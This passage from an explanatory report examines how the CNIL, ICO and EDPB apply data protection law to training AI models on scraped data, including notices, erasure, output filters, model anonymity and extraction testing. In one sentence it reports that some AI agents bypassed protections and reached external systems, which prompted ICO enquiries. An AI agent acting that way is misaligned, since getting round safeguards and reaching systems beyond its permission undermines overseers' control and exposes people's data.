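Two proposals to give people more control met resistance from industry. The first was a list of people who do not want their data scraped. Many contributors called it unworkable because developers have no link with those people and struggle to identify them. Some suggested that a public body should run it, like Bloctel, France's register for refusing telemarketing calls. The CNIL continues to encourage such tools. The second proposal was a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI. Many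 of the companies that could have joined opposed it, and the CNIL suspended the project because it feared that few would sign up.

### When a general notice is enough

A developer that obtains data indirectly must normally inform each person within a month. It may publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In *Informing data subjects* (2026), the CNIL weighs the burden of contacting people against the intrusion into their privacy. A company that reuses customers' data and still has their email addresses should write to them. A company that scrapes comments without collecting names or pseudonyms can usually publish a notice, because it would have to gather more personal data to find the authors. If it collects names, it must consider whether it could reach people, for example through the website's messaging system.

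Developers wanted the CNIL to presume that informing people individually would take disproportionate effort for all large language models. The CNIL refused to treat the volume of data alone as sufficient reason, but said that a general notice will usually be enough for low-risk data from many websites, such as open encyclopaedias, when people cannot be unaware that the data is public.

The notice must also describe the sources. The CNIL had proposed asking for details such as web addresses, but many contributors objected that this would reveal trade secrets or help attackers extract data. In its *Synthèse des contributions* (February 2025), which covers the responses on information and rights, the CNIL partly accepted these objections. A developer that uses a few sources must generally name them, while one that uses many may list categories and some main examples. Publishing web addresses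 is now only good practice. A developer that scrapes millions of sites could therefore write "specialised discussion forums", which would not tell a forum's members whether their forum was included.

The CNIL also recommends that developers wait a reasonable time between informing people and training a model, because objecting after training is much harder. Contributors asked how long the wait should be, and the CNIL left the decision to developers.

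### When data cannot be found or removed

The CNIL applies Article 11 to training datasets much as the ICO does. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), it adds that a developer does not have to keep names or other identifiers just to answer future requests. A developer that has indexed its dataset by web address could find someone's text if the person supplied the addresses of the pages. The developer may ask for proof only if it reasonably doubts whether the data belongs to the person.

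Finding a person's data in a trained model is harder than finding it in the training data, because the effect of each piece of data is spread across the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI prepare prompts to test what a model has retained about a person. People can also propose their own prompts. A correct answer does not prove memorisation, since the model may have produced it from other patterns. If the developer can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, it should tell the person that the model may have retained their data.

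When someone asks to correct or erase their data, or objects to its use, the CNIL's default remedy is to change or remove the data in the training set and retrain the model. A developer can handle several requests by retraining once. It has one month to respond under the GDPR, plus two more if requests are complex or numerous, and can filter the model's outputs until it retrains. It must then give users the updated model and may need to require them by contract to stop using old versions.

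Some contributors called retraining disproportionate for any general-purpose model. Others considered a six-monthly cycle workable, and one argued that the GDPR offers no basis for an exemption. The CNIL chose a case-by-case test that compares the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person with the cost to the developer. It gives two contrasting examples:

- A public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. Because retraining is very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse.
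- A customer discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer had not objected to the training.

The CNIL recommends filters as a fallback when retraining is disproportionate, provided that the developer can show that users cannot bypass them. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can reveal who is on it. One trade association doubted that filters work well enough. The CNIL acknowledges that filters leave the data in the model, which also concerned the ICO.

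Filters will probably become the usual remedy for the largest models because retraining them is so expensive. The CNIL also links retraining to whether the developer still has the training data. A developer that has properly deleted the data will find it harder to correct the model, so following the retention rules can make it harder to fulfil the right to erasure.

### Whether the model itself contains personal data

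These rights apply to a model only if it is not anonymous. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the CNIL requires anyone who trains a model on personal data to assess whether the model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, using means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant.

Warning signs include names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and a model designed to generate content similar to its training data. A large language model trained on unmodified web data shows enough of these signs to need testing. The developer should try simple attacks first and then harder ones. If a simple attack succeeds, the developer can stop and treat all the training data as easily extractable, or continue testing to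 learn which types of data are most exposed.

A company can also place a model that is not anonymous inside a system with strong protections, such as filtering outputs and blocking direct access to the model. Using the system may then fall outside the GDPR, but only if the company has tested it against attacks. If someone later extracts personal data, the company may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

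The July 2025 texts also cover annotation, the labelling of training data. Labels should be accurate, objective and limited to what training requires. Where a developer may lawfully use sensitive labels, the CNIL suggests, for example, recording skin colour as a pixel value instead of guessing someone's ethnic origin. It also advises developers to control access to training data, log changes and use verified software for security. It notes that attackers may find it easier to exploit an ordinary software flaw than to extract data from a model.

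When it announced these texts, the CNIL said its series on development was complete and promised further recommendations in the second half of 2025. These would explain how model developers, companies that adapt models and other users share responsibility. They would also cover open-source release, after the CNIL removed a safeguard on that subject from its draft following the consultation. The CNIL also announced PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model processes personal data.

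The English versions of the main sheets date from 5 January 2026, and several still describe the guidance on responsibilities as forthcoming. The CNIL's English list of AI publications has no such guidance among its 2026 items up to 20 November. The list includes an August update to a tool for tracing which openly released models derive from which others.

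## What have regulators and AI developers done since?

Since 2025 the ICO has supervised the largest AI developers directly. By 8 October 2026, ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, but the ICO acknowledged that current training practices still make it hard to comply with the law. In the EU, Ireland's regulator now takes the lead in overseeing OpenAI. The EDPB has issued an opinion on AI models and draft guidelines on scraping that take an approach close to the CNIL's.

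### The ICO's supervision of AI developers

In June 2025 the ICO published a strategy on AI and biometrics. According to a summary on Mondaq, the ICO planned to ask developers of foundation models for assurances about how they protect personal data, and to set out what it expects of them. A foundation model is a general model, such as a large language model, that companies can adapt for many products.

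The ICO chose 11 developers for its programme. According to Stan, it considered how large a share of the UK market each company had, how likely the company was to break the rules, and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data. Ten have made changes or promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh was xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation, which was still under way in October 2026.

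In February 2025, the ICO said in response to a freedom of information request that it had not yet contacted the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its lawful basis for training or its impact assessments.

The ten companies' commitments include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes for processing personal data while developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment, the written record of the three-part test.

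Both examples address faults the ICO found in 2024, when it criticised vague purposes and poor transparency. Anthropic's change is aimed at the right people, since someone who has never used a chatbot may still have posts in its training data. But both examples concern how a company describes its processing, and neither requires the company to collect less data or remove anything from a model.

In January 2026 the ICO reported that its work had led Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to change their generative AI products. The changes included pausing some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

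### What the ICO now expects

The ICO published its expectations on 8 October 2026 in a report called *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. As Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, summarises them, developers that train models on personal data must:

- identify a lawful basis
- provide meaningful transparency
- enable people to exercise their rights
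- show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

The ICO had made most of these demands in 2024. Many developers would find the last one hardest to meet, because few of those that responded to the ICO's consultation could supply verifiable evidence that their safeguards worked.

According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the report also covers how developers can lawfully use special category data and whether foundation models may contain personal data. The ICO pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data from models. This data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service). Extraction is a security risk as well as a privacy one, because an attacker could use a recovered password to break into an account.

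Special category data is a harder problem. Jameson writes that no condition in Article 9 of the GDPR applies neatly or generally to model development. Explicit consent is impractical for the same reasons as ordinary consent. Another condition covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, so it does not cover a post about someone else's illness. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce said in a May 2024 report that data is not manifestly made public just because anyone can read it.

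The ICO acknowledged that developers are far from full compliance and that current practices "present technical challenges" under data protection law and the principle of data protection by design. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, gives the example of removing a person's details from a trained model, which the ICO accepts is still an open problem. Developers and civil society groups argued over the same problem in 2024.

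The ICO said it was "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government". This wording leaves open whether the ICO wants Parliament to relax the rules or only to clarify them. It also expects privacy-enhancing technologies to improve, which could make compliance easier without a change in the law.

In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked the ICO for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and the ICO replied on 29 May. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Information Commissioner John Edwards resigned in June 2026 and the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, temporarily took over his responsibilities.

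### Grok, AI agents and the statutory code

The ICO says it will work with developers that engage constructively and will intervene when organisations "expose people to avoidable harm". Its Grok investigation is the main test of that promise. Poireault reports that the ICO is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC over their processing of personal data in relation to Grok and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and video. Because the case concerns harmful output, it may end without a ruling on whether scraping the web to train a model is lawful.

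The ICO has also made enquiries about AI agents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems. It then held a six-week call for evidence, which closed on 20 November 2026, on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy does not excuse poor compliance.

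The ICO will use the responses in future guidance and in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. A statutory code has more force than ordinary guidance because courts must take it into account where it is relevant. The law firm Slaughter and May reported early in 2026 that the code was expected that year. The ICO listed the code among its work for 2026/27 in May, and had still not published it in October. Until it does, developers have to rely on the 2024 response and the October 2026 report.

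### Who handles OpenAI in the EU

The CNIL planned to examine complaints about OpenAI in 2023, but does not appear to have announced an outcome. OpenAI had no office in the EU then, so any national regulator could investigate it separately, which is why Italy could act alone in March 2023.

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company became responsible for its European users. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment is its lead regulator for cross-border processing, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now leads on OpenAI. The CNIL can still receive complaints from people in France and object to the DPC's draft decisions, but it no longer decides such cases alone. It would lead on a developer based in France, such as Mistral AI.

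The CNIL's advice on training therefore applies to more developers than the CNIL can enforce it against. Most of the largest American developers have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the DPC's interpretation matters more to them than the CNIL's. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. That inquiry addresses the legality of training more directly than the ICO's investigation seems to.

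### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

The DPC also asked the EDPB for a common European position. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on 17 December 2024, five days after the ICO published its consultation response. The opinion covers anonymity, legitimate interests and the consequences of unlawful training.

The EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Under its test, a model is anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, including data that users obtain unintentionally through queries. The CNIL adopted this test in its July 2025 advice.

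The EDPB accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interests if they pass the three-part test. It said that developing a conversational agent to assist users, for example, could qualify as a legitimate interest. In the balancing test, regulators should consider whether people know their data is online, where the developer obtained it and what relationship, if any, they have with the developer. Safeguards can change the outcome of this test. For scraping, the EDPB suggested excluding risky sources, respecting robots.txt files and offering a list through which people can object before collection. The CNIL later made respect for robots.txt compulsory, which is stricter than the EDPB's opinion.

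The EDPB also considered what happens to a company that deploys an unlawfully trained model. Osborne Clarke notes that the ICO had not addressed this question in its response. Suppose a retailer buys a customer service chatbot from a company that scraped a public forum without a lawful basis:

- If the model still contains personal data, the retailer should make appropriate checks before using it, for example on where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The unlawful training may affect the lawfulness of the retailer's own use.
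- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. The retailer still has to comply when it processes its customers' questions, but the developer's infringement does not make that processing unlawful.

This gives a developer a strong commercial reason to show that its model is anonymous. It also means a company could break the law while collecting data and still sell a usable product, although it could be penalised for the collection. The EDPB said that regulators can order a developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

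### Sensitive data collected by accident

The opinion did not cover special category data. The EDPB addressed such data in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026*, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened to comments until 30 October. The final version may differ.

The EDPB accepts that a developer with good filters sometimes cannot know in advance whether it will collect such data. Its exception for incidental collection, drawn from *GC and Others*, applies case by case, and only if the processing resembles a search engine's and the developer did not intend the collection, could not easily have foreseen it, and prevents the data from spreading.

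If someone mentions a neighbour's cancer on a gardening forum, a developer collecting posts about plants could plausibly show that it neither intended nor foresaw collecting the remark, and strong protection against extraction could keep the remark from spreading. A developer that scraped a cancer support forum would not qualify, because it could easily have predicted that the posts would discuss people's health.

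The comparison with a search engine is the weakest part of the draft, and opponents of the CNIL's scraping advice had already objected to it. Few developers could use the exception if regulators read this condition strictly, but a loose reading would do little to limit scraping.

The ICO warned in 2024 that court rulings on search engines may not apply to generative AI. A British developer therefore has less reason than a French one to expect accidental collection to be excused. Jameson finds the UK and EU positions broadly aligned, but says they differ on special category data, practical detail and documentation requirements.

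| Issue | ICO | CNIL | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for commercial scraping | Legitimate interests is the only realistic option | Usually legitimate interests | Legitimate interests is possible if the developer passes the test |
| Sensitive data collected by accident | Developer's lack of intent is generally no excuse; doubts about search engine rulings | Not automatically unlawful if the developer excludes what it can and deletes the rest on discovery | May escape the prohibition under four conditions (draft) |
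| Personal data in a trained model | Possible, depending on the model | Developer must test unless the model is clearly not anonymous | Possible unless the likelihood of extraction is insignificant |
| Output filters | May not be sufficient to fulfil people's rights | Fallback when retraining is disproportionate | One possible safeguard in the balancing test |

### Changes to the law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends the UK GDPR but does not create a lawful basis designed for AI training. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2026) explains that organisations can now rely on "recognised legitimate interests" without a balancing test, for listed purposes such as national and public security. Building a commercial chatbot is not on the list, so a developer that scrapes the web still has to pass all three parts of the ordinary legitimate interests test.

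The Act has more effect on deployers. According to the law firm CMS, organisations may now rely on legitimate interests when they use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, provided the decision involves no special category data. They must explain how they use automation and let people contest a decision and obtain human intervention. A bank could use this route to assess loan applications automatically, but not to justify how the system's developer obtained the training data.

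The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The amended GDPR would state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test and safeguards including an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for special category data that remains in a dataset or model despite efforts to avoid collecting it. Developers would have to remove any such data they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in outputs.

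These amendments need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. They would mostly confirm what the CNIL and the EDPB already accept on lawful basis. The Article 9 exception would make a bigger difference, because developers would no longer have to argue that they resemble search engines. The right to object would also be stronger than in the CNIL's advice, which recommends letting people object without giving reasons but does not require it in every case.

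### Can developers comply, and should regulators wait?

Developers' main complaint is that regulators demand things nobody yet knows how to do. They cannot reliably find one person's data in a large model, remove it cheaply or keep every sensitive remark out of a scraped dataset. The ICO's October report strengthens this complaint, since the regulator now accepts that the technical challenges are real and has raised them with the government. A rule that no large developer can fully meet also gives companies little guidance on which imperfect measures are acceptable.

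The best reply is that developers chose the methods that created the problem. People already had legal rights to access, correct and erase their personal data when companies began training on scraped text, and a company that cannot uphold those rights could use less personal data or license its sources. Privacy International made a version of this argument in 2024. The argument is persuasive for a narrow product such as a customer service chatbot, but less so for a general-purpose model, because regulators have not shown that a developer could build a comparable one without large-scale scraping.

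The opposite criticism is that the ICO's approach leaves unlawful training uncorrected. If a company had no lawful basis for collecting people's posts, clarifying its privacy policy afterwards does not create one. The ICO has secured commitments from ten companies but has not announced whether their past training was lawful, and they can keep selling the models in the meantime.

In the ICO's defence, two years of scrutiny produced changes at ten companies, while a formal case against just one could take longer and end in an appeal. An order to erase data would also face the technical problem the ICO has acknowledged, unless it required the company to retrain or withdraw the model. The ICO can still investigate a company that breaks its promises.

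This defence depends on what the ICO does next. The ICO says it is monitoring progress, but the published examples are mostly about documentation, which is the easiest part to check and the easiest for developers to change. The commitments on rights will be a better test, because a person who asks a company to remove their data from a model will find out whether the company can do it.
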